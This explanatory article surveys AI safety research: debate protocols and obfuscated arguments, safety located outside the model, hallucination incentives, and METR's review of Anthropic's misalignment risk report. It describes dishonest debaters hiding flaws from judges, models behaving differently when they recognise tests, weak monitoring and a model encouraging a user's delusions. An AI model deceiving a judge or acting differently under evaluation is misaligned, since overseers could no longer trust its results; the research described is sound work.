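The UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million for research grants. One line of the Institute's own research addresses people's inability to judge work beyond their own skill, a problem that Casper and colleagues called fundamental.

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. Suppose an answer rests on an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. If the opposing system can point to the faulty step, the judge only has to check that step.

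In a debate, a dishonest system may be able to construct an argument whose flaw neither its opponent nor the judge can locate, even though the opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The question is whether the rules of debate can let the honest side win without much more computing power than the dishonest side. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proves that one set of rules does this if arguments are stable, which roughly means that their conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their steps.

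To succeed in practice, debate would have to help people judge real questions that they could not judge alone, even when one side was trying hard to deceive them. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers they know but the judges do not. Casper and colleagues object that if an AI system helps supply the feedback, the developer also needs a reason to trust that system. This objection would apply even if debate did well in such tests. Debate is meant to reduce the need for trust by setting the systems against each other, but two copies of one model might share a false belief.

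### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this research is wrong to look for safety in the model itself. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on context the model lacks. For example, a model asked to write a polite email inviting customers to view an invoice cannot determine whether the sender is a real shop or a scammer who will link to a page that steals passwords. Refusing all such requests would deny help to real shops, and training cannot supply the missing information. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for anything bad. Email filters and browsers can examine the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there.

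On this view, some jailbreaks are neither bugs nor open research problems, because the safeguard belongs outside the model. The argument is strongest when the answer is ordinary and the harm comes later, as with the email. It is weaker for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, because these are rarely safe to give to an anonymous user and the later defences are poor.

It also does not cover harm that occurs in the conversation itself. When a model encourages a distressed user's delusions, no later filter can intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argued in 2023 that training a model to behave well protects against accidental harms, though not intentional ones. Both are also among the experts listed as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

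### Incentives or mechanism

Researchers also disagree about whether fixing hallucination still requires a scientific advance. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, argues that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations more to tests that reward guessing. If they are right, much of the remedy is a change in scoring that developers and leaderboard makers could make now, and this might do more good than grants for new architectures.

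Released models give each side some support. Gemini 4 Argon rarely gave a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience, so next-token prediction does not force a model to state falsehoods often. But it also gave far fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.2, which guessed more. Better incentives can make a model more cautious, but they have not yet produced one that gives as many right answers as Fable and as few wrong answers as Argon.

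### Confirming that a problem is absent

Even if a method succeeded, developers would still have to show that it had worked. On 20 October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

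METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was judging one company's evidence, but Anthropic publishes more about its safety work than most developers, so it is unlikely to be the only one with this difficulty.

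Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day could have about 3,000 failures daily. More tests would lower that limit, but only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, no number of passed tests can show that its failure rate in real use is low.

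Limited capability is also a temporary reason for confidence. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do much damage, the case for their safety weakens with each more capable release, even if their alignment stays the same.
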